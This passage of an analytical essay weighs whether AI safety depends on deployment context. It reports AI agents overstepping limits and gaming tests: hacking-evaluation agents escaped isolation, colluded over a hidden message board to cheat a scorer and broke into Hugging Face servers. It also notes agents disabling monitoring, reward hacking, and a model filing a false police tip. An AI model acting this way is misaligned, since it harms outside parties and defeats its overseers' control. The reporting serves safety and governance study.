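| Keeping track of earlier messages | 4 | 3 |
| Maintaining a shared understanding | 2 | 4 |
| Sharing the work of correcting mistakes | 1 | 1 |
| Adapting to the particular user | 1 | 1 |
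| Reflecting a real workflow, with its rules and review | 1 | 10 |

The main finding is the row of zeros, which shows that none of the 16 benchmarks measured whether a model helps people check its answers. A patient who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one needs that help. Using real people's questions did not solve the problem. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, where people talk to models and vote on the answers, but it scored 0 on three aspects for which Chatbot Arena got partial credit.

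The coders agreed on 120 of 128 scores, though less reliably about incomplete requests. Under their strict scoring rule, the HELM benchmark received a 0 for helping users check answers because its measures of explanation serve researchers. One coder would have given it partial credit for those measures. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that a rubric from another research tradition would produce a different audit.

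### The same scaffold on three models

The second study was a trial with three models, four scaffolds and 15 medical, legal and technical prompts, which makes 180 transcripts. Twelve of the prompts left out something important. The scaffolds were sets of standing instructions: a plain chatbot, one that asks for missing information first, one that proposes a plan and waits for approval, and one that states its confidence and assumptions and suggests ways to check the answer. The coders did not know which scaffold had produced which transcript. These are the average scores, out of 2, for helping the user check the answer to an incomplete prompt:

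| Model | Plain | Asks first | Proposes a plan | Supports checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Context changes which model is best, since a firm would choose Llama if it compared the plain models and Claude if it compared them with the checking scaffold. But a chatbot firm that wrote careful checking instructions around GPT-4o would have gained nothing on this measure. How the developer trained the model partly determines what a deployer can achieve through context, which is a problem for anyone who would leave safety entirely to deployers and users.

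The trial is small, with each score based on 12 answers, and the differences between Llama's scores were not statistically significant. The checking scaffold asked for the same features that the coders scored, so Claude's result mostly shows that it followed instructions. GPT-4o's flat score may not be typical, because the paper includes an example conversation from outside the trial in which GPT-4o, under the checking scaffold, did list its assumptions and ways to verify its answer. No users took part, so the trial cannot show whether users would have checked the answers.

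Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that a result at one level gives only an upper bound for claims at higher levels. This fits the medical trial, in which people did worse than the models alone, but not the researchers' own trial, in which a scaffold raised Claude's score from 0.42 to 2.00. A model's score by itself can therefore understate as well as overstate performance at higher levels.

A much larger experiment gives a better idea of how often scaffolds matter. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran 60,112 evaluations of six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds made almost no difference to measured safety on average, but the third, which splits a task between several copies of a model, lowered it by 7.3 percentage points. This scaffold often dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so some copies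 were answering a different kind of question. The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%.

These averages can hide large effects in opposite directions, so they don't show that testers can ignore scaffolds. On a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the task-splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, an average change of one point. Testing the model alone may be close enough for many combinations, but nobody can tell which ones are the exceptions without testing them. Gringras concludes that testers need to examine each configuration.

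### Why a car can have stated limits

Engineers in older industries have long tested products for particular uses, an approach that McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call downstream safety in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Engineers start with an application and its hazards, meaning situations that could lead to harm. They work out which failures could cause each hazard and add controls, then write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. Regulators can base their approval on the safety case. Upstream safety, the usual approach for general-purpose models, starts with what a model can do. Developers run benchmarks and red teams, then retrain the model or add filters.

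McDermid and colleagues give the example of the same humanoid robot used in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can use. In the factory the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they start work. A safety case for one setting would miss the main danger in the other.

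A self-driving car has an operational design domain, a description of the roads, speed limits and weather it is meant for. This gives engineers specific questions to answer, such as whether German road signs would confuse a car designed for French ones. A regulator can then approve the car for only those conditions. A general-purpose model has no such description. One person may use it to draft a will and another to ask about tablets, and a firm may adapt it for something its developer never considered.

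Even a simple component is hard to assess for every use. A car-industry standard allows engineers to analyse a part out of context, and McDermid and colleagues describe what this involves for an electric motor. A car might have one motor per wheel, one for a whole axle, or motors only at the back. Covering all these arrangements is more complex than analysing one actual design, and a language model has far more uses than a motor.

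The two approaches also have very different standards. Downstream engineers may aim for one unsafe failure in a million hours or operations, while attempts to jailbreak models have succeeded in tens of percent of tests. McDermid and colleagues point out that whether this success rate is acceptable depends on the use and on the other protections around the model.

Judging those protections still requires knowledge of the model. Suppose a health assistant gives dangerous advice in 1 answer out of 100, and a separate checker misses 1 dangerous answer in 100. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, 1 answer in 10,000 is dangerous and gets through. If the checker is built on the same model and has the same blind spots, the figure could be as high as 1 in 100. Safety engineers call failures that share a cause in this way common mode failures. McDermid and colleagues want upstream testers to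 describe the typical ways a model goes wrong, so that downstream engineers can work out what each would mean in their own application.

### Too many contexts to test

One objection to testing in context is that no one can test every context. Five models, twenty sets of instructions, ten sets of tools and ten groups of users make 10,000 combinations. Testing each with 600 conversations, the number each group had in the medical trial, would take six million conversations. Tests of the model alone are cheap and easy to repeat, and they allow fair comparisons between developers.

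Weidinger and colleagues propose starting with a few likely uses and following the steps a person would take in each, giving priority to the riskiest. They admit this will miss things, so they also want monitoring after release and a quick way for people to report harm. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that laboratories test their models with the same few scaffolds so that results are comparable. They also want researchers to report which model, scaffold and setting they tested, and to write "not measured" where they have no evidence.

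Another reply is that no single party has to test everything. The chatbot firm in the running example only needs to test its own assistant with its own patients, which is one combination or a handful. The medical trial paid its participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. The doctors' and researchers' time would have cost more, but a company selling health advice could probably afford a similar test. It would have to repeat the test whenever its supplier changed the model, which might happen several times a year. Dividing the testing this way helps little with a general assistant offered directly to the public, because the developer is then responsible for all the contexts at once.

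Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that tracking clicks, repeat visits and completed tasks measures whether a product meets the company's goals. Companies may say that this tracking already tests their products on real users, but it would count a patient who leaves satisfied with a wrong answer as a success.

Automation could reduce the work that testing requires. McDermid and colleagues think it is essential, since engineers do most safety analysis by hand and cannot keep up with general-purpose AI. But simulated patients have failed to predict results with real ones, which is a reason for caution about automated tests. Mathematical proof is not a ready substitute for testing. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, notes that formal verification can provide guarantees but copes badly with large systems and with properties that depend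 on meaning.

### Who would run the tests and who would pay

Weidinger and colleagues give the main responsibility for each layer to whoever is best placed to test it. Model developers would test capabilities. Firms that build applications would test human interaction, because they design the product and can see how people use it. Governments and other outside bodies would often be best placed to study systemic effects. In the running example, these roles would fall to the model developer, the chatbot firm and a health authority, although the chatbot firm would need the clinic's help to reach real patients. The roles overlap, and a developer that sells its own app has to test both capabilities and human interaction.

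The party best placed to run a test may have little reason to pay for it. One set of capability tests serves every customer, so a developer can spread the cost across all of them. An interaction test mostly benefits one product, and the firm can include the cost in the price the clinic pays. Systemic tests are harder to fund because many of the people they protect, such as patients waiting in a hospital crowded by needless visits, are not customers. Public money or a charge on the industry seems more realistic for these tests. *Science of Safe AI* makes a related argument that governments should fund safety research because companies find it hard to make money from safety.

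One party can also pay for a test that another party runs. A developer that sees the same test often enough will start to improve its score on that test, whether or not the model gets safer. Weidinger and colleagues therefore want to keep the tests that support public assurances away from the people who build the systems. Outsiders can't do all the testing, because it requires knowing how a system works. McDermid and colleagues say that in established industries, developers do much of the analysis, and the scrutiny is generally more independent when the potential harm is greater.

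The same division affects regulators. A shipping authority can assess an AI system that plans voyages, but it has neither the legal power nor the staff to examine risks outside shipping. McDermid and colleagues would leave such applications to the existing authorities and have a national AI regulator handle direct uses of general models and failures that cross sectors, such as the booking systems for every form of transport breaking down at once. Authorities would report faults with wider implications to the national regulator, which would share what it knew about the models with them.

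## Dangerous capabilities and autonomous agents

Dividing testing among developers, application firms and public bodies protects people only if the tests come before the harm, and with the most capable models they may not. This problem is part of the strongest objection to the strong thesis, which holds that nobody can meaningfully ask whether a model is safe without specifying a context. According to the objection, some risks are present in almost every context where a model is used, and others arise before anyone has deployed it.

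If a model can find unknown flaws in software and break in through them, its risk r(m, c), in the notation used earlier, is high in nearly every context c where it has tools and a connection to other computers. A contextualist can correctly reply that the same model is harmless on a disconnected machine in a locked room. But someone has to know what the model can do before deciding that it needs to be isolated.

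The objection is stronger for a model's capabilities than for its dispositions. Capabilities are what a model can do when someone sets it up to succeed. They lie mostly in the trained parameters, so a thief who copied the parameters would get the capabilities without the safeguards around them. Dispositions, or what a model tends to do in a given situation, also come from training but may change a great deal with the instructions, tools and task.

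### Why checks before sale may come too late

*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, describes the problem of timing. Under the product safety model, a developer builds a system, and an evaluator then either approves it for use or sends it back for more work. This suits cars, because a faulty brake line poses little danger to the public until the car is on a public road. Korzekwa gives two reasons why the model suits advanced AI poorly.

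The behaviour of a finished system under test is a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards. In an experiment with simulated evolution, a researcher measured how fast each new digital organism copied itself in an isolated test environment, and removed the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stopped copying themselves there. Contextualists can easily accept this point, since it implies that results from one context may not hold in another.

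A harder problem for context-based accounts is that an AI system can cause harm while its developer is still building and testing it, if it finds a way to affect things outside the test. Approval before release comes too late to prevent this harm, and almost all of it falls on outsiders. In 2023 the evidence for this was thin. Korzekwa's examples were a game-playing program that exploited a bug to raise its score, and the computer worm of 1988, which reached an estimated 6,000 machines within a day even though it could not plan.

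Korzekwa offered no replacement for the product safety model and thought that rules of that type might still be useful alongside others. The safety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs suggest one possible replacement. They cover the building, staff and procedures, and apply long before there is a product to sell. These rules control a context, so a contextualist has no reason to reject them, but accepting them means giving up the idea that all the contexts that matter lie downstream of the developer.

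### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent (a model that uses tools to work through many steps by itself) must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the agents on isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. It also switched off some of the safeguards it uses with customers, because refusals would make it hard to measure how well the models could hack.

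OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the isolation failed, letting agents reach the internet and break into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They used login credentials left exposed online and previously unknown software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data.

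OpenAI had trained the models, deployed them and set their tasks, so it was developer, deployer and user at once. Hugging Face was the third party, like the cyclist in the clinic example. Others contributed to the conditions for the attack. A supplier's software had flaws, and the makers of ExploitGym had unintentionally included impossible tasks. These count as causes in the sense Porter and colleagues recommend, but only OpenAI decided whether to run the test and how to contain it.

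OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

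OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement, on 21 July, that the models had been looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly looking for information about the automatic scorer. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden answer for any task. But they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and they spent days looking for a way around that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved any score.

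The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and then cited the goal of finding a solution. A few agents refused to take part, and at least one tried to stop the transfer of private data. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in quickly.

### What OpenAI knew and what California alleges

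The first messages between agents date from 12 May, during training. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Staff traced the activity to agents in an evaluation and decided the evaluation did not need to stop. By 4 July the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, and investigators found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and a new message board appeared the next day.

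Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to discover its own part in it. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI in a post on 25 July to publish the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for building cyber defences.

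California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that Bonta called the incident "entirely foreseeable" and accused the company of running dangerous models in a flawed testing environment. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state also argues OpenAI is a public nuisance because its conduct could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. Neither claim, as reported, depends on OpenAI having sold or released the model. The state wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from the practices at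 issue, none of which would directly compensate Hugging Face.

The complaint covers more than the Hugging Face attack. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta as saying that the attack was one of "80 known incidents", which he blames on a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety, and cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to switch off monitoring.

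OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards, and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from instructions. He also said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide safety standards.

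This reply works better as a complaint about fairness than as an answer to whether the harm was foreseeable. If every major laboratory knew about the problem before July, OpenAI presumably knew about it too. Foreseeability depends more on the kind of harm that could follow than on the exact route to it. OpenAI could not have listed flaws that nobody had discovered, but by 5 July it knew that agents in one of its hacking evaluations had taken control of an internal system. It restarted such evaluations two days later.

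OpenAI's better defence is its claim that the leaders who made that decision while handling the July outage did not know about the message board or see the significance of agents communicating. But other employees had seen the board in May and June. It is hard to see why a company should escape blame because its staff did not pass on what they knew, though a court may take a narrower view of what the law required. OpenAI's blog post concedes that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, while its technical report, dated the same day, makes the weaker concession that they "could have".

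Some officials have described the incident in the language of product safety. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage, and Korzekwa thought the product safety approach would miss harm from unreleased models.

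### Was it the model or the test?

The attack may have happened because training had given the models bad dispositions, or because an unusual test setting drew out behaviour that would otherwise have been rare. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the incident as much a failure of alignment (training a model to behave as intended) as of security.

The case against the model is based on what OpenAI found in its training records. Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the main model. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it found a way to copy the original, and the training process rewarded the result. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also increased sharply during one of these runs. Some early episodes occurred during tasks unrelated to hacking. In May, for example, an agent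 that could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet tried to break through its restrictions to get them. ExploitGym's instructions were also clear that only the specified flaw would count.

Some of the evidence for blaming the setting comes from the 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board, and some were allowed far more than OpenAI's customers can buy. Monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI later measured how often models tried to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym, and found that using the instructions and software that surround its models in ordinary products could reduce the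 rate more than a hundredfold.

OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This may be too optimistic, because the company had already improved the monitors using examples of the behaviour they had missed. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages from other agents. But persistence is a disposition, and OpenAI values it in its products.

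The hundredfold drop shows that the setting mattered, but not that the model's dispositions were harmless. Suppose that 5% of runs led to an attempted break-in without the safeguards and 0.05% with them. The missing figure is the rate, also without the safeguards, for an equally capable model that had never gained anything by cheating in training. If that rate were also about 5%, the setting would explain most of the behaviour. If it were close to 0.05%, the training would explain as much as the setting, because changing either one would have prevented nearly all the attempts.

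Several experiments could help to separate the two explanations.

| Experiment | Expected result if dispositions were the main cause | Expected result if the setting was the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Run an equally capable model, never rewarded for cheating, in the original setting | Far fewer attempted break-ins | About as many attempts |
| Run the original model in the original setting with solvable tasks only | Attempts remain common | Attempts become rare |
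| Give the original model impossible office tasks, with no messages from other agents | It often exceeds its permissions | It usually stops or reports the problem |

Investigators would need to count attempts as well as successes, because better isolation could stop every break-in without changing how often agents try. Mixed results are also likely. A disposition may appear only when a task is impossible, in which case whether the model or the task is the cause depends partly on how "cause" is defined.

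Outsiders cannot run these experiments. After the incident OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted researchers' access to it, so Wijk and colleagues could not query it. This was a sensible security measure, but it removed access to the most direct evidence. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the safeguards were effective, though OpenAI did ask them to consider whether the nature of the benchmark had contributed. The independent evidence is therefore more informative about the test than about the model, and most of the evidence on training comes from OpenAI.

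The independent report also calls for caution because OpenAI could remove non-public information from it, although its introduction says that any omission important to the conclusions is noted. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. To review so much material, they also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and found that it often accepted an agent's point of view uncritically. According to The Decoder, METR had already asked companies, before the independent report came out, to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated to find out how training and deployment conditions produced the behaviour.

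The most plausible account on present evidence is that training made this behaviour possible and the setting made it common. This is good evidence for the weak thesis, since the same kind of model seems to have been far riskier in one setting than in another. But even a low rate can produce many attempts when models run on a large scale. If attempts fell from 1 run in 100 to 1 in 10,000, a company with a million runs a day would still have 100 attempts a day. The real figure for everyday tasks could be much lower, because few involve hacking.

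Which explanation is right hardly affects who was responsible in July, because OpenAI controlled both the training and the test. It would matter more if different companies controlled them. Suppose a bank buys access to a similar model for security exercises and turns off the safeguards, and the agents attack another company. If the model's dispositions were the main cause, the developer supplied a fault that the bank could neither see nor train away. If the setting was the main cause, the bank removed the protections that would have prevented the attack. If the developer knew how the model behaved without safeguards and did not warn the bank, it would share the responsibility under either explanation.

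### Claude on other people's websites

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

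In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A more convincing tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person, and nobody would have told them its source for two months.

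The case has less to do with dangerous capabilities than the Hugging Face attack does. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and filling in a web form takes no special skill. The harm depended on context, specifically the model's access to a live website, and Anthropic responded by removing that access. The case also weakens the idea that only the most advanced models need containment while their developers are using them. Once again the developer was also the deployer, and someone outside the company was affected.

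### Choosing the context because of the capability

A developer that finds a dangerous capability can respond by restricting who may use the model. It first measures what the model can do, then looks for users who would benefit greatly and are unlikely to misuse it. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's skill at hacking. They were to use it to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Once a developer has better safeguards, it can offer similar capabilities to the public, as Anthropic did with Fable.

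Restricted release is based on the idea that a model can be too dangerous for the public and still useful to a company repairing its own software, which fits the weak thesis well. But Anthropic had to ask what the model could do before it could decide on a context, and that is hard to reconcile with the strong thesis. OpenAI now also ties monitoring to capability in its own research. It requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in training and evaluations whenever the agents have tools and the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

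Choosing the users also gives the developer more responsibility. A company that sells access to everyone can often truthfully say that it does not know what its customers are doing, but this is much harder to say about a few dozen organisations it picked for a stated purpose. Those organisations also take on duties, such as protecting their access and using the model only for that purpose.

The protection is temporary. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, which suggests that other developers may reach the same level within a year. Organisations outside the programme also have to defend themselves without the model. OpenAI runs its own trusted access programme for security teams, and added Hugging Face only after the attack.

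Restricted release also does not deal with harm during development. Nobody outside OpenAI could use its internal research model, yet that model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Limiting access protects the public from other users, but protecting the public from the developer's own tests requires isolation, monitoring and a willingness to stop. Under OpenAI's new procedures, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If staff had applied that rule to the alert of 27 June, they would probably have stopped the evaluation.

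### The restatement of November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their 2024 essay before agents had done anything like this. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They want institutions to reform, and they consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

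Resilience is a good answer to part of the objection. If dangerous capabilities will spread whatever any one developer does, potential victims need to be able to withstand attacks, whether the attacker is a criminal or a runaway test. Hugging Face's own staff and software detected the intrusion before OpenAI discovered that its agents were behind it. This example is only partly reassuring, because most of the agents had already stopped by the time Hugging Face locked the rest out. Wijk and colleagues think some external process probably ended their runs. A smaller organisation might also have taken much longer to notice the intrusion.

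The argument about pace is a weaker answer to the objection. Hospitals and banks take years to reorganise around a new technology, which slows both the benefits and the harms of using it. But the attack on Hugging Face required only a developer with a capable model and an insecure test environment, so slow adoption did not delay it. Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Much of hacking has checkable results, because an attempted break-in either works or does not, so their own account gives a reason to expect rapid progress there.

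The context-based position is a reasonable answer to the claim that capability alone decides how much harm AI will do. It does not remove the need to measure capabilities before choosing a context, or to regulate what developers do with unreleased models. Institutional reform could include rules for internal testing, such as outside inspection and a duty to report escapes promptly. Someone who accepts such rules can keep the weak thesis but must give up the strong one for models that can hack, because the rules apply before anyone has specified a use.

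## Whether a user's misuse clears the developer

No outside user chose the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI had nobody to pass the blame to. In ordinary misuse, such as when a fraudster asks a model for an email, sends it and takes the money, the developer can blame the user and reply that it only supplied a tool. This reply may sound even more convincing if a model's risk depends on who uses it and why. Both sides of the American gun debate have argued over the same reply for decades, and so have philosophers of technology.

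### The neutral-tool argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A tool has no purpose of its own.
2. The same tool can serve good ends or bad ones, and its user decides which.
3. Whoever decides to do harm is responsible for that harm.
4. So when someone misuses a tool, the user alone is responsible.

The premises are plausible for a hammer, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The third premise makes the user responsible but doesn't rule out that others are too. The argument also needs the premise that one person's decision to do harm cancels the responsibility of everyone who made the harm possible or easy. Few people accept this in general. If a man tells a pharmacist that he plans to drug his wife, and the pharmacist sells him sleeping pills anyway, hardly anyone would excuse the pharmacist on the grounds that the husband made the decision.

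Pitt (2014) gives the fullest defence of the first two premises, in *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies*. According to Miller (2021), in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Pitt reasons that if an object contained values in any interesting sense, someone could observe them there, and nobody can. The test case is a set of low bridges over Long Island's parkways. The planner Robert Moses supposedly built them low to stop buses, and so keep Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches, though historians dispute the story. Pitt imagines looking at a bridge's blueprint, which gives its height, and asks where on the page the racism is. Pitt also worries that people who deny neutrality are looking for an excuse, when someone who uses a machine to do harm chose to do so and "can't blame the machine".

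A user's misuse does not clear the developer, who can be careless even if the tool is neutral. In an earlier paper, *Ethical Colonialism*, Pitt (2004) places values in human decisions, including those about design and manufacture. To understand the values surrounding the contraceptive pill, Pitt would ask a woman why she uses it and the manufacturer why it chose those materials and that shape of dispenser. One could equally ask an AI developer why it trained a model on certain data, or why it released the model before anyone had set up checks on accounts.

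Miller rejects neutrality. On Miller's test, an object embodies a value if a function expresses that value, the object needs certain physical features to perform the function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. One of Miller's examples is a city bench divided into single seats by high bars, which stop homeless people from sleeping on it. Most of what a general-purpose language model can do would be neutral on this test, because there are many good reasons to want a model that writes persuasive emails, but an app that only removes the clothes from photographs of real people would not be neutral.

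Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, also argues that an object's moral character can change if most people use it for something better or worse than its designers intended. Heyndels counts some unintended harmful effects towards that character too, such as those of a camera that tracked a white woman's face but not a Black man's. The designers may not have known about such effects, but Heyndels thinks their ignorance is sometimes culpable, especially when the technology is new and many people will use it.

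Pitt and Heyndels disagree about whether things can contain values, but they agree that people, including makers, are responsible for those things. In cases of misuse, the agreement matters more than the dispute, because even if a developer showed that its technology was neutral, it would still have to justify its own decisions.

### Latour's reply from the gun debate

In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, the French sociologist Bruno Latour (1999) gives a different argument against the idea that tools are neutral. He compares two slogans. "Guns kill people" treats the gun as if it acted by itself, while the National Rifle Association's answer, that people kill people, treats the gun as only a means to what the shooter already wanted. Latour admits that nobody holds either view in so pure a form, but he objects that both assume the person and the gun have fixed natures before the person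 picks up the gun.

Latour describes someone who is angry and wants revenge but isn't strong enough to take it, and then picks up a gun. The person may carry out the original plan, using the gun only as a tool. Or they may end up doing what the gun is designed to do, as the slogan "guns kill people" suggests. Latour thinks it is more common for a new goal to emerge that matches neither the original plan nor the gun's function. For example, someone who meant only to injure now wants to kill. Latour treats the person and the gun together as the one who acts, and concludes that everyone and everything involved must share responsibility for the action.

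Something similar may happen with language models. A fraudster who would have sent one clumsy message to a few hundred people can now plan thousands of tailored conversations in languages he doesn't speak. He didn't have this plan before he had the model, so the model did more than speed up a plan he already had.

But how often tools change people's goals is an empirical question, and it probably varies from person to person. Miller carried a rifle for about three years in a non-combat military role and compares it to carrying a heavy broomstick. He also quotes Geoffrey Canada, who felt like a superhero when he carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx.

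Latour also uses "responsibility" in a sense close to causing, the least demanding of the four senses distinguished at the start. A gun can't owe a duty, deserve blame or pay compensation. Pitt objects in the 2004 paper that having to walk around a tree doesn't make the tree an agent. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, applies Latour's passage to AI and repairs this weakness. Singhal argues that an action may belong to the whole combination of people and machines, but only the people and institutions involved can answer for it, each according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene, all of which can be checked. The fraudster knows everything about his own fraud and can stop it at any time. The developer knows nothing about that one email, but it may know a lot about how fraudsters use its model and can act against many of them at once.

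The second premise of the neutral-tool argument, that the user decides what the tool does, fails more often as tools become more autonomous. According to an essay on value neutrality published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), autonomous weapons can kill people by themselves. In a less dramatic case, a user might ask an agent for a list of sales contacts, and the agent might break into a rival's database to get one. The user chose neither the method nor the harm, so this isn't misuse, and the developer can't defend itself with the neutral-tool argument.

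### Why dependence on context does not excuse the developer

According to a context-based account, a model's risk varies with the context. The neutral-tool conclusion, that the developer has no responsibility for harm a user does, follows from this only with an extra premise, perhaps that a party is responsible for a risk only if the risk is the same wherever the product is used. That premise is false for almost any product, as a small calculation with invented figures shows.

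Suppose fraudsters use a model in 1,000 attempts to steal money. Where banks warn customers about unusual payments, 20 attempts succeed, and where they don't, 100 do. Suppose also that the developer could stop half of the attempts by checking accounts. That would prevent 10 thefts where banks give warnings and 50 where they don't. The risk depends heavily on context, but the developer can halve it in both settings, and its precaution prevents more thefts where the risk is higher.

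A developer also causes some of the variation between contexts. It decides who can have an account, what to tell deployers about the model's weaknesses and whether anyone reads reports of abuse.

Miller makes a parallel point about values. A gun floating in outer space has no moral significance, and neither does one found by aliens it can't hurt, so any values the gun has are relative to a context. But this leaves the question open, because within a context the values may still lie partly in the object, and the object may also help to shape the context.

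*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) holds both that risk depends on context and that those who provide a model bear responsibility for giving people access to it. In the paper's example, false statements from a model may be a high risk when someone asks about politics and a low one when someone is writing fiction. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise think developers should morally bear some of the cost of defences outside the model. Contextualists who excuse the developer are therefore making a further claim, beyond the claim that risk depends on context.

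### An unforeseeable misuse

A man asks an assistant for a week of dinners for his elderly father. He cooks the ones that contain grapefruit because he knows grapefruit reacts dangerously with his father's heart medicine. The assistant contributed to the harm, but nothing distinguished this request from thousands of innocent ones, and the developer had no reason to think of recipes as a weapon.

To count a harm as foreseeable, a developer must be able to foresee it in enough detail to do something about it. Every developer knows that some people will use ordinary information to hurt someone. If that general knowledge were enough, every misuse would be foreseeable, and foreseeability would not help decide which harms a developer is responsible for. If several poisonings involving grapefruit and medicines came to light, the next one would be foreseeable, and the developer would have to consider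 adding a warning about the combination. Even then the right choice might be unclear, because a warning that protected some people taking those medicines would also show some users how to poison someone.

The developer deserves no blame for the first poisoning if it had made a reasonable effort to learn how people misuse its assistant. But a company that never opened its abuse reports can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know what was in them, because that ignorance is culpable in Heyndels' sense.

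### A foreseeable misuse with a cheap remedy

Take the earlier example of an account that requests emails in the names of forty different banks. Suppose the developer has received complaints about this pattern for a year but does nothing, although it could have staff review such accounts for $200,000 a year. The reviews would delay 2,000 honest customers, at a cost of about $20 each, and would prevent 500 thefts of $1,000. The total cost would be $240,000 and the benefit $500,000, counting only thefts that the fraudsters could not have carried out with another tool (the marginal risk).

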